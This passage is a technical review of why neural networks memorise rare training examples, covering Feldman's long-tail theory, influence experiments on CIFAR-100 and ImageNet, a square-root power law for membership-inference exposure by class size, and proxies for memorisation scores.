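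The definition concerns a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation. It compares the distribution of labels that models from repeated training runs give to this example with the distribution they give to a random member of the same subpopulation. For any set of labels, the probabilities under the two distributions must differ by at most 1 − λ₁. The theorem then holds with λ₁τ₁ in place of τ₁. If λ₁ were 0.5, the loss in the Zipf example would be 3.5 points instead of 7.

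A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has perfect coupling if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman proves that linear classifiers with wide margins also have strong coupling when the data have very many dimensions and the subpopulations point in nearly independent directions. For deep networks he offers only the analogy that their last hidden layer behaves somewhat like both of these classifiers. A network could instead fit a rare picture through a watermark that no similar picture shares, in which case memorising the label would not improve accuracy on new data.

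### Which groups lose most

The theorem also gives the extra error caused by preventing memorisation. Feldman computes this error for an algorithm whose memorisation score can't exceed 0.5 for any example, on three problems with ten classes and Zipf frequencies.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
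| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The same figures apply if the rows are groups within one dataset. A group with a fifth of the examples loses more than twice as much accuracy from the same limit, which agrees with experiments on differentially private training. But variety can reduce accuracy about as much as scarcity does, since a group with the same number of examples and five times as many subpopulations also loses about twice as much.

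### Evidence from retrained networks

The theorem doesn't establish that real datasets have the right frequencies or that real networks have the right coupling. Feldman and Zhang looked for signs of both, using the thousands of models they had trained on random 70% subsets of the data. The typical error of an estimated memorisation score is at most about 0.05 with 2,000 models and about 0.035 with 4,000. They also used these models to estimate the influence of a training image on a test image, which is the probability that a model labels the test image correctly when the training image is in its data, minus the probability when it isn't. An example's memorisation score is its influence on itself.

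They first removed the 32% of ImageNet examples with scores of at least 0.3 and retrained. Accuracy on new images fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but it understates the value of the memorised examples, since about a third of the randomly chosen ones would also have had high scores. But deleting an image removes everything the network could learn from it, including general visual features, so the 3.4 points can't all be the benefit of memorising labels.

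The search for influential pairs tests the theory more directly. If memorising a rare example helps a network classify the rest of its subpopulation, some test images should depend heavily on a single memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang counted pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

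| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9% of the test set) | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |

The low figures for MNIST are what the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples per class.

Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images therefore helped the networks classify a few similar images and hardly any others, which is good evidence of coupling in deep networks.

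The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their influence on the same test set. A new test set would probably show a smaller drop. Some of the pairs also result from how the data was collected. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or from photographs of one scene taken as a set. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set.

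Most memorised images had no detectable effect on any test image. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images scored above 0.25, and at most about 6% of them appear in the pairs. The theory predicts a similar result. If each of the 18,099 were a singleton from a group with the average frequency in the Zipf example, 0.47/50,000, the 10,000 test images would contain about 1,700 members of these groups in total. The observed 1,015 pairs are of the same order, although nobody knows whether the frequencies in CIFAR-100 follow a Zipf distribution.

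### Memorising irrelevant detail

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which contain only a few bits of information each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that for some problems a nearly optimal learner must retain much of the example itself, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, each example is a long string of zeros and ones. Each subpopulation fixes the values at a small set of positions, and coin flips fill in the rest. The learner must say which subpopulation a new string comes from. If the strings have 10,000 positions and a subpopulation fixes about 300 of them, two strings from the same subpopulation will agree at about 5,150 positions, while two unrelated strings will agree at about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that has seen only one string from a subpopulation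 doesn't know which 300 positions matter. It can recognise another string from that subpopulation only because the two agree at slightly more positions than unrelated strings would, so it can't discard much of the first string without losing that signal.

Brown and colleagues show that any learner close to the best accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all the bits in the training data, even though most of those bits are random. A learner that fully knew the subpopulations could reach that accuracy with a far smaller model. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and, from the models' outputs, reconstructed an average of more than 97% of each singleton's bits. Standard training can therefore retain such detail, at least on data designed to require it.

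The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable simplification for images or language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as each example mixes useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell the two apart.

The result also depends on having very few examples per group. With enough data, singletons disappear, and a learner can compare several strings to find the positions where they always agree. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the required memorisation falls as examples are added. For strings like those above, each further example from a group cuts the irrelevant information that a learner must retain by a factor of about four. In another problem, the learner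 must distinguish a cluster of points in *d* dimensions from points scattered around the origin. With *k* examples of the cluster, it must retain at least on the order of *d*/*k* bits of irrelevant information about them.

For moderate *k*, simple algorithms come close to this limit, so more data is the only way to reduce memorisation in the cluster problem without losing accuracy. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu extend the argument to mixtures of many clusters, where clusters with fewer training examples add more to the total a model must memorise. This is a reason to expect more memorisation in small groups even when every group has more than one example.

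### Combining memorised features

In Feldman's theorem, the benefit of memorising a singleton depends on the frequency of its own subpopulation. This may underestimate the benefit if a model can also use what it memorised in other contexts. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the target is a weighted sum of them. Suppose that a rare feature appears in only one training example, together with several common ones. The other examples determine the weights of the common features, so the rest of this example's target must come from the rare one. A model that fits the example exactly therefore learns the rare feature's weight, and can use it in combinations that never occurred in training.

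They also tested small neural networks that had to add up the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from a different collection, each of which appeared in only one training example. Each test example combined two of these ten characters. A network that processed the three pictures separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept the network from fitting the training data as closely, its test loss was 2.87. A network that processed all three pictures together had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay. Memorisation therefore helped only when the architecture let the network recombine what it had memorised.

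The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence that memorisation is necessary. Such strong weight decay can impair a network in other ways. The test also reused the same ten pictures, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise a new drawing of a rare character. Zhou, Ma and Ge also point out that memorisation can harm composition, for instance when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

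### Rare groups and rare labels

The theorem has no term for the number of examples in a class. A minority class of near-identical road signs needs almost no memorisation, because a model can infer the label of the others from any one of them. Rare classes and rare subpopulations are the same only in datasets with very fine-grained labels, where each class is a subpopulation of a broader category.

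A small class count can still increase memorisation by leaving fewer examples for each subpopulation. For example, a class might consist of 100 equally common subpopulations. With 5,000 training examples, each subpopulation has about 50, and there are almost no singletons. With 50 training examples, about 31 are singletons, and about 60 subpopulations don't appear at all. This would also produce class sensitivity, since most new pictures from the class would come from subpopulations that the model has never seen. But if all 50 examples came from one subpopulation, the class would be just as rare, and the theory would predict neither increased memorisation nor class sensitivity.

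Li and colleagues criticise existing work for failing to separate valid rare examples from noise. In Feldman's model this is deliberate, because nothing about a single example indicates how common its group is. Real data often contain such hints. For example, an image may be blurred beyond recognition, or its closest neighbours may all carry a different label. A learner that used these hints could skip some of the useless examples, so the theorem rules out selective memorisation only where the hints are missing.

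### The prior and the meaning of the score

The size of the predicted loss depends on the prior, which nobody knows for a real dataset. If all labels are correct, the best algorithm fits every example under any prior, so a learner doesn't need to know the frequencies to do well. But the seven-point loss in the Zipf example is an illustration, and a different prior could make the loss negligible. The pairs in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are evidence that some groups have frequencies around 1/*n*, but they don't show how much of the data such groups make up.

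Some experiments seem to contradict the theory. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that several regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced its ability to fit random labels with little effect on its accuracy with real ones. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their accuracy on new data was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the techniques prevented a nearly perfect fit, and with those two, accuracy on real data fell along with the ability to fit random labels. The reply is convincing, because a network that can't fit an entirely random dataset may still memorise a fifth of a real one.

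A newer objection is that Feldman's memorisation score measures generalisation, meaning whether a model can classify an image correctly without having trained on it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which makes this argument, measures memorisation by how accurately a network can predict labels randomly assigned to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure doesn't correlate with Feldman's score.

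This objection is partly right. Modern networks fit nearly all their training examples, so an example's score is close to one minus the accuracy on it when it is left out of training. A high score therefore identifies an example whose label can't be reliably predicted from the rest of the data. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which only concerns whether fitting such examples improves accuracy. But because the score concerns only labels, high scores in a minority class are not enough to conclude that the model has retained more detail from its pictures.

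### Pretrained features

Feldman's calculation assumes that the model learns only from the dataset in question. Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a much larger collection. Such a network may recognise an unusual woodpecker as a bird even if the new dataset contains no other woodpecker. If pretraining allowed the model to label 70% of singletons correctly without having seen them, instead of the 10% expected from guessing, the loss in the Zipf example would fall from about 7 points to about 2.4.

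There is little evidence on this. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. One of their tasks was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. They found the same pattern on two other language tasks. The highly memorised sentences also tended to be atypical. Many of the negative sentences in the top tenth for memorisation praise part of a film before condemning the whole. On average, 36% of their phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative sentences.

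Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the benefit of memorised examples, but the effect is small, and the study didn't include a network without pretraining for comparison. Its scores also approximate the effect of removing each example rather than measuring it by retraining. Jebreel and Sánchez found that membership inference on CIFAR-10 succeeded much less often when the networks started from pretrained weights, which suggests that pretraining reduces the need to memorise. A better test would train the same network on the same data with and without pretraining, and compare how much accuracy each loses when its memorised examples are removed.

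## The view that each example's influence is diluted by its classmates

A network that starts from pretrained features may have little need to memorise its new training examples, but each example still influences the result to some extent. According to the dilution account, an example shares that influence with the others in its class, so each example in a small class has more influence. Tobaben and colleagues (2024, since revised) derive this for data without a long tail and a classifier that gains nothing from memorising any particular example.

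### A classifier made of class averages

In their simplified classifier, every input is a vector, a list of numbers such as the features that a pretrained network computes from a picture. Training averages the vectors in each class. To score a new input for a class, the classifier takes the inner product of the input and the class average, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher score means greater similarity. The examples of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud around a true mean, with no subpopulations.

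Suppose that a class has *S* training examples. Each contributes 1/*S* of the average, so putting a particular example *x* into the training set in place of another from its class changes the score of *x*, on average, by

⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩ ÷ *S*

where *m* is the true class mean and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. An outsider can't observe this shift directly, because the score also depends on which other examples happened to be in the training set. The average of *S* random draws varies in proportion to 1/√*S*, so the standard deviation of the score is

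√(*x*ᵀΣ*x*) ÷ √*S*

Here Σ describes the width and shape of the cloud, and √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*) is the standard deviation of the inner product between *x* and one random member of the class.

How easily a test can detect the example depends on the ratio of the shift to the chance variation. The shift falls as 1/*S* and the variation as 1/√*S*, so the ratio falls as 1/√*S*. The table shows this ratio for a typical example, for which both numerators equal 1, and for an outlier with ten times the shift and the same variation. The last two columns give the true positive rate of the best possible test at a false positive rate of 10%. In this model that test is LiRA, because the scores follow a bell curve exactly.

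| Examples per class | Shift, typical example | Chance variation | Ratio | Typical example detected | Outlier detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 10.6% | 16.7% |

A test that guessed at random would also flag 10% of members, so the typical example is nearly safe in a class of 1,000. The outlier in that class is exactly as exposed as the typical example in a class of 10, because its shift is ten times as large and it needs a hundred times as many classmates for the same protection.

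None of this requires memorisation in Feldman's sense, because training on *x* would seldom change the label the classifier gives it. Leaving *x* out would hardly affect accuracy on new data either.

However, the derivation doesn't explain class sensitivity, because the brief retraining applies the new pictures' gradients at a fixed learning rate, without averaging them with those of the earlier examples. The number of earlier examples in a class can therefore affect the size of the change only through what the model has already learned, such as its residual error on that class.

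### The power law

For large *S*, Tobaben and colleagues prove that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ (1 ÷ √*S*) × (*e*^(−*z*²/2) ÷ √(2π)) × (|⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩| ÷ √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*))

The left-hand side is the test's advantage over random guessing. The factor 1/√*S* on the right is the effect of the class count, so a hundred times as many examples reduce the advantage to a tenth. A log-log plot of the advantage against the class count is therefore a straight line with a slope of −½.

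The factor with *z* depends only on the test's false positive rate. *z* is the corresponding number of standard deviations, about 1.28 for a rate of 10% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The last factor measures how far the example lies from its class mean, relative to the spread of the class. It is zero for an example at the mean and doesn't depend on the class count, so the effects of a small class and of an unusual example multiply. If no example lies further than some fixed distance from its class mean, adding enough examples to the class will protect all of them.

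A separate analysis of linear regression gives a similar result. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, compare a model's squared error on a data point when the point is left out of training with its error when the point is included. For *n* data points with *p* features each, the expected difference is approximately

2ε²*h* ÷ (*n* − *p*)

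where *h*, the leverage, measures how far the point's features lie from the centre of the data, and ε is here the difference between its actual outcome and the one that the true relationship predicts. The most exposed points are therefore both unusual and hard to predict. The shift in the model's prediction is of order 1/*n* and the chance variation of order 1/√*n*, so detectability again falls as 1/√*n*.

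But *n* is the size of the whole dataset, because every data point helps determine the same weights. In the class-average model, each class has its own average, so only classmates dilute an example's influence. A real network lies somewhere in between, because all classes share its early layers but each class has its own output weights.

The 1/√*S* rate also assumes that the outsider doesn't know the other training examples. Someone who knew all of them could calculate the class average without *x* and measure exactly how much *x* shifts it, however large the class. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that the law may fail against an attacker who knows other parts of the dataset.

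### Measurements on fine-tuned image models

To test the law, Tobaben and colleagues used a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, already trained on a large version of ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a new final layer, a linear classifier much like the class-average model. They used six datasets, with 2 to 100 classes and 8 to 65,536 examples per class. Each attack used 256 comparison models, and the figures are medians over six repetitions.

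| Dataset | Examples per class | Detected at a false positive rate of 10% | Detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Camelyon (tissue samples, 2 classes) | 256 | 26.6% | 3.2% |
| | 4,096 | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| | 65,536 | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 91.0% | 46.0% |
| | 128 | 32.2% | 8.2% |
| | 2,048 | 14.8% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 16 | 81.4% | 32.4% |
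| | 128 | 43.3% | 11.4% |

Each step for the first two datasets multiplies the number of examples by 16, so the advantage should fall by a factor of four. On CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 10%, it falls from 81 percentage points to 22.2 and then 4.8, by factors of 3.6 and 4.6. On Patch Camelyon, it falls by a factor of 3.8 in the first step but by more than 8 in the second, which is faster than the law predicts.

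The logarithm of the advantage is close to a linear function of the logarithms of the class count and the number of classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the linear fit accounts for 93% of the variation (R² = 0.93). The slope for the class count is −0.51 at a false positive rate of 10%, almost exactly the predicted −0.5. At 0.1% it is −0.63, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes −0.5.

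The steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean the theory is wrong, because the law is an approximation for large classes. It understates the exposure of examples in small classes, especially at low false positive rates, so a line fitted to classes of all sizes will tend to be too steep. The same line predicted results for a different pretrained network, ResNet-50, with an R² of 0.79 at the lowest of these false positive rates and 0.91 at the highest. It also worked well when the researchers adjusted small components throughout that network as well as the final layer.

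### The most exposed examples

An average can fall while a few examples remain easy to detect. For Patch Camelyon, Tobaben and colleagues trained 257 models and calculated each example's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. They then ranked the examples by exposure and tracked several points near the top, such as the level that only one example in a thousand exceeds. The slopes at these points were between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the theoretical value.

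For the most exposed example, the slope was only −0.27. Halving its exposure would take about 13 times as many examples per class, compared with four times as many under the square-root law. With 65,536 examples per class, the test still detected the most exposed member 49% of the time, even though the average was barely above guessing.

The slope for the maximum should be shallower for three reasons. The law applies only once the example's shift is small compared with the chance variation, and for an extreme outlier this takes a very large class. The slope did steepen to −0.35 among classes of at least 32,768. A larger dataset is also more likely to include an extreme example, so the maximum doesn't follow the same example as the class grows. Finally, each rate is estimated from only about 128 models that trained on the example, and the highest of more than 100,000 noisy estimates is likely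 to be too high.

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, also found that distance from the class matters. In models that generalise well, the training examples that were still exposed were often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples. This agrees with the last factor in the power law, although Feldman's theory would also lead us to expect it.

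### How many examples would be enough

Tobaben and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how large a class must be before membership inference does no better than differential privacy would allow. For a privacy level ε and a small slack δ, the guarantee implies

true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, for example, the true positive rate is at most about 0.27%. The table gives the number of examples per class at which the predicted rate falls to the limit, for a dataset with two classes and a δ of 0.00001. The first three columns of results are for the average example, and the last is for the most exposed one.

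| ε | Average, false positive rate 10% | Average, 1% | Average, 0.1% | Most exposed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

A minority class of a few hundred examples is far below most of these numbers. Even the average example needs about 19,000 classmates to match ε = 1 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A class that large still wouldn't have a formal guarantee, since a stronger attack might exist.

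The worst-case column is very uncertain, because its smallest number is a hundred times the size of the largest class in the experiments, which had 65,536 examples. Extrapolating from the 49% detection rate measured at that size, using the steeper slope for large classes, gives about 700,000 examples for ε = 1, a tenth of the number in the table. By either estimate, no realistic minority class would be large enough for dilution alone to protect its most unusual members.

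### Training from scratch and the number of classes

The fitted line is much less accurate for networks trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues compared it with two results by Carlini and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 with 2,500 examples per class, the line predicts a true positive rate of about 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the measured rate was 8.4%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 examples per class, it predicts about 8.5%, but the measured rate was 27.6%.

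One possible reason is that all the weights of such a network come from the private data, so an example can influence the features as well as the final layer. Another is that Carlini and colleagues used a stronger version of the attack, which also tests altered copies of each picture. The power law also might not hold for large networks trained from scratch, because it requires the ratio of shift to chance variation to approach zero as the class grows. This is easy to prove for an average but unproven for a network that can fit each example separately. Two data points that differ in both the class count and the number of classes aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

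The number of classes also matters, which the class-average model doesn't predict. With 32 examples per class, a classifier for 2 of the CIFAR-100 classes had a true positive rate of 3.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 64 classes the rate was 21.1%, even though the total number of training examples rose from 64 to 2,048. In the fitted line, having ten times as many classes doubles the advantage at this false positive rate but raises it by only about a quarter at 10%. Classes compete for probability through the softmax in a trained final layer, rather than having separate averages, which may account for the discrepancy with the class-average model.

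This result counts against the version of the dilution account in which the size of the whole dataset protects each example. It also means a dataset with hundreds of rare classes, such as a catalogue of species, is likely to leak more than a dataset of the same size with only two classes.

### Rare and common classes in one dataset

All these experiments used balanced datasets. Tobaben and colleagues varied the number of examples per class by enlarging or shrinking every class together, so the law they measured describes how exposure differs between datasets. It doesn't imply that, within one dataset, a class with 50 examples is ten times as exposed as a class with 5,000.

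The class-average model implies this dilution, other things being equal. Each class could have its own *S* without changing the derivation, since the score for a class depends only on that class's average. But a network trained on imbalanced data has features that mostly reflect the majority, and it may also under-learn the minority. Tobaben and colleagues observed that classes of equal size also differ in exposure. They leave the causes, such as how varied or well separated the classes are, to future work.

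Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, tested the effect of class size directly. They reduced automobiles to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, then raised their share in steps to 10%, at which point the classes were balanced. When automobiles made up 5% of the data or less, they had less than half as many examples as any other class. At those levels, membership inference was more accurate for automobiles than for the dataset as a whole, and the gap widened as their share fell. In the balanced dataset, automobiles were less vulnerable to it than average.

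This is good evidence that rarity itself increases exposure, because the same class goes from safer than average to less safe than average. The size of the effect is also plausible under the dilution account, by which a class with half as many examples as the others should have about 1.4 times the exposure it would have at equal size. That is enough to overtake the average if the class started up to 30% below it. But the experiment varied only one class, and it reported the attack's accuracy, which can hide how the attack performs at low false positive rates.

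Truex and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets. In census records where fewer than a quarter of people earn over $50,000, the high earners became more exposed as a decision tree overfitted more. In a set of face photographs, the attack was right for 76.9% of images of women, which made up less than a quarter of the training data, and for 68.2% of images of men. It was right for 89.9% of images of racial minorities and 62.8% of images of white people.

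They explain that members of a minority class have "fewer other instances amongst whom they can hide", which is the dilution account. They also say that models overfit minorities and have poor accuracy on new examples of them, which is a different explanation. The face experiment can't separate the two explanations, since the groups may have differed in variety and difficulty as well as in number.

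Small groups also create a measurement problem. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks on models that were independent of their training data, so the correct result was zero for every group. One common method, which picks the loss threshold that best separates a group's members from its non-members, still gave an exposure of about 4% for a group of 50. With so few records, some threshold will separate them by chance. An attack whose rule was learned from separate comparison models had no such bias. Truex and colleagues used an attack of this kind, so the bias is unlikely to explain their results.

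Kulynych and colleagues used the unbiased attack to compare two groups in synthetic data, one with 2,500 members and the other with between 100 and 2,500. The smaller the second group, the more exposed it was relative to the first. The models classified new data almost perfectly, so the effect doesn't require poor learning of the minority. A small gap remained in the neural networks when the groups were equal in size, as might be expected, because the researchers had made the second group harder to classify.

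The tests on real data compared racial groups in census and hospital records. A neural network with 32 hidden units showed significant differences between groups in both datasets, while ordinary logistic regression showed none in either. People from each group appear under both labels, so the groups are not label classes. A group's size can matter only if the model treats its members differently in some way.

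*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Its theory assumes that groups have different distributions and that different parts of a large network specialise in different groups. A member of a small group then shares those parts with few others, even if the whole dataset is large. In its experiments, minority subgroups leaked more across all the datasets tested. The theory also includes how well the classes are separated, so it allows for causes other than the number of examples.

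The direction of the effect within one dataset is therefore well supported, but these experiments don't establish that exposure falls with the square root of the class count. Testing that would require using a dataset with many different class counts, rotating which classes are rare, and measuring each class's true positive rate separately at a low false positive rate. A slope near −½ across the classes would support dilution, while a steeper slope would suggest that small classes have an additional disadvantage, such as poorer features or less accurate predictions.

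## Whether a large gradient means memorisation

Measuring exposure class by class takes hundreds of comparison models, and estimating memorisation scores takes thousands. Class sensitivity needs only one trained model and a few new pictures of each class, so it would be an easier substitute if high sensitivity meant high memorisation. But class sensitivity is measured on new pictures, while a memorisation score applies to a picture in the training set.

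### The generalisation gap of a single class

The link between them is Feldman's result that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap in expectation. An example's score is the error on that example of models trained without it, minus the error of models trained with it. A model trained without the example has never seen it, so over many random training sets, the average error of such models on the missing example equals their error on new data from the same source. These models have *n* − 1 training examples instead of *n*, but Feldman notes that this typically changes the error by less than 1/*n*.

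He states the result for a whole dataset. With fixed class counts, the same argument works inside a single class *c*:

mean memorisation score in *c* = accuracy on training examples of *c* − accuracy on new examples of *c*

This requires the training examples of the class to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. Forty frames from one video of a stop sign would violate this condition. The model might fail on other stop signs, producing a wide gap, but each frame would have a memorisation score near zero because the model can learn its label from the other 39. Very small classes are also a problem, since removing one example from a class of five removes a fifth of its data. The equality also holds only on average over training sets and runs. If a single model gets about half of 50 new pictures right, the standard error of that accuracy alone is about seven percentage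 points.

Gradients depend on probabilities, whereas the memorisation score counts correct labels. Usynin and colleagues write the definition so that any measure of performance can take the place of label accuracy. With the probability of the correct label as the measure, the identity becomes

mean memorisation in probability = mean residual error on new examples − mean residual error on training examples

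The two versions can give different results. Suppose that a model gives each new picture of a rare class a probability of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.06 for each of ten others. It classifies all of these pictures correctly, so correct classification doesn't require memorising any labels, even if training on a picture would raise the probability of its correct label from 0.40 to 0.98.

### A fitted class and an unfitted one

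The residual errors in this table are invented for illustration.

| Class | Residual error on training examples | Residual error on new examples | Mean memorisation in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fitted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Rare, fitted | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Rare, never fitted | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

In a model that has fitted both classes, the training examples of the rare and common classes have the same residual error, so their gradients don't distinguish the classes. Gradients on new pictures do, because the rare class has 12 times the residual error of the common class there. The rare class also has about 19 times the memorisation. In such a model, high class sensitivity is a good sign of memorisation.

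The unfitted class has the highest residual error on new examples and the lowest memorisation in the table. The model has learned almost nothing from the class's few images, so leaving one out would barely change the model. The CIFAR-10 class that Bachoc and colleagues cut to 50 images was in this state for about 60 epochs.

Sensitivity and memorisation can move in opposite directions during one training run, so a fall in sensitivity does not show that memorisation has fallen. If the rare class starts out unfitted and the model then fits it, the class's residual error on new pictures falls from 0.92 to 0.60, and sensitivity falls with it, while memorisation rises from 0.02 to 0.58.

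### Where each signal sits in the network

Feldman and Zhang tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer. They trained a ResNet-50 network once on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images and kept the input to its last layer as a fixed description of each image. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on these descriptions, each on a random 70% of the images. This was 720 times as fast as training whole networks, but it failed to detect memorisation. Only 38 images had an estimated memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The last layer has more than 200,000 weights, so the failure probably isn't due to a lack of capacity.

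Their explanation is that the lower layers had already memorised the unusual images, by learning to give them descriptions close to those of other images in the same class. Even a last layer that had never trained on such an image could then label it correctly. The accuracies fit this explanation. New last layers trained on 70% of the data reached 75.8% on new images, about the same as the original network trained on all of it, while whole networks trained on 70% reached only 72.3%. The descriptions evidently carried information from the images left out of the last layers' training.

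The experiment therefore shows that little remains for a last layer to memorise once the layers below have fitted the data, but not that a last layer cannot memorise. When Tobaben and colleagues trained a last layer on features from a network that had never trained on the private images, membership inference worked very well for small classes.

Class frequency, by contrast, is easy to find in the last layer. Each class has its own bias and output weights there, and the stationary balance relates a class's errors to its count. Someone who examined only the last layer might therefore identify the rare classes correctly but miss nearly all the memorisation in the network.

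Later research hasn't settled where memorisation happens. Usynin and colleagues describe work that places it in the last layers, where networks form their predictions for difficult examples, and work that traces it to individual neurons scattered across many layers. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, also see no consensus. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in groups of ten classes, then took its lower layers from various stages of training and fitted new last layers to one of the groups. Even when the lower layers had been trained on other groups, the new last layers correctly classified many images that have high memorisation scores in ordinary training. The last layers can therefore do some of the fitting when the lower layers haven't. But ten classes are easier to tell apart than a hundred, so these images may have needed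 less memorising in the smaller task.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. One finds the layer at which a correct prediction first appears, and the other finds the weights that change when an image is left out of training. The two methods could give different results for the same image.

### Loss and gradient size as stand-ins

True memorisation scores take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for quantities that are faster to compute and rank examples in the same order. They usually judge these quantities by their Spearman correlation with the memorisation scores. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

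The size of an example's loss or gradient at the end of training is the easiest candidate measure of memorisation to compute, but a fitted network has a small error on every training example, memorised or not. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, tested the loss on a network that classified all CIFAR-100 training images correctly. The loss had a correlation of 0.51 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, but it identified only 19 of the 500 most memorised images, compared with about five for a random choice of 500 images. Usynin and colleagues likewise conclude that gradient size often correlates with memorisation but doesn't measure it directly.

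Measures that follow an example throughout training predict memorisation much better. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) correlates several measures with memorisation scores. A negative correlation means that examples with a high value on the measure tend to be less memorised.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
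| Probability of the correct label, averaged over training | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Loss curvature, averaged over training | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Change in predictions after retraining on new data | 0.67 | 0.62 |

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds correlations of similar strength in a different family of image networks, and the probability of the correct label again has the strongest correlation.

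The averages correlate with memorisation because networks tend to fit memorised examples late. An example with a large gradient for most of training is likely to end up memorised, even though its gradient is tiny by the end. In imbalanced data, however, networks also fit whole rare classes late. A network might take many epochs to fit fifty nearly identical road signs, which would give them a low average probability even though each has a memorisation score near zero. The correlations in the table come from datasets with classes of equal size, where class rarity can't delay fitting. They may be considerably lower when class counts vary.

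The measure in the last row of the table is the most similar to class sensitivity. Both briefly train a finished model on new data, but this one then measures how much the model's predictions on its *training* examples change. A large change suggests that few other examples support the prediction. Kozal and colleagues similarly found that when their network began training on new classes, it forgot images with high memorisation scores sooner than others. The correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 makes brief retraining a useful indicator of memorisation, provided the training examples are available to test afterwards.

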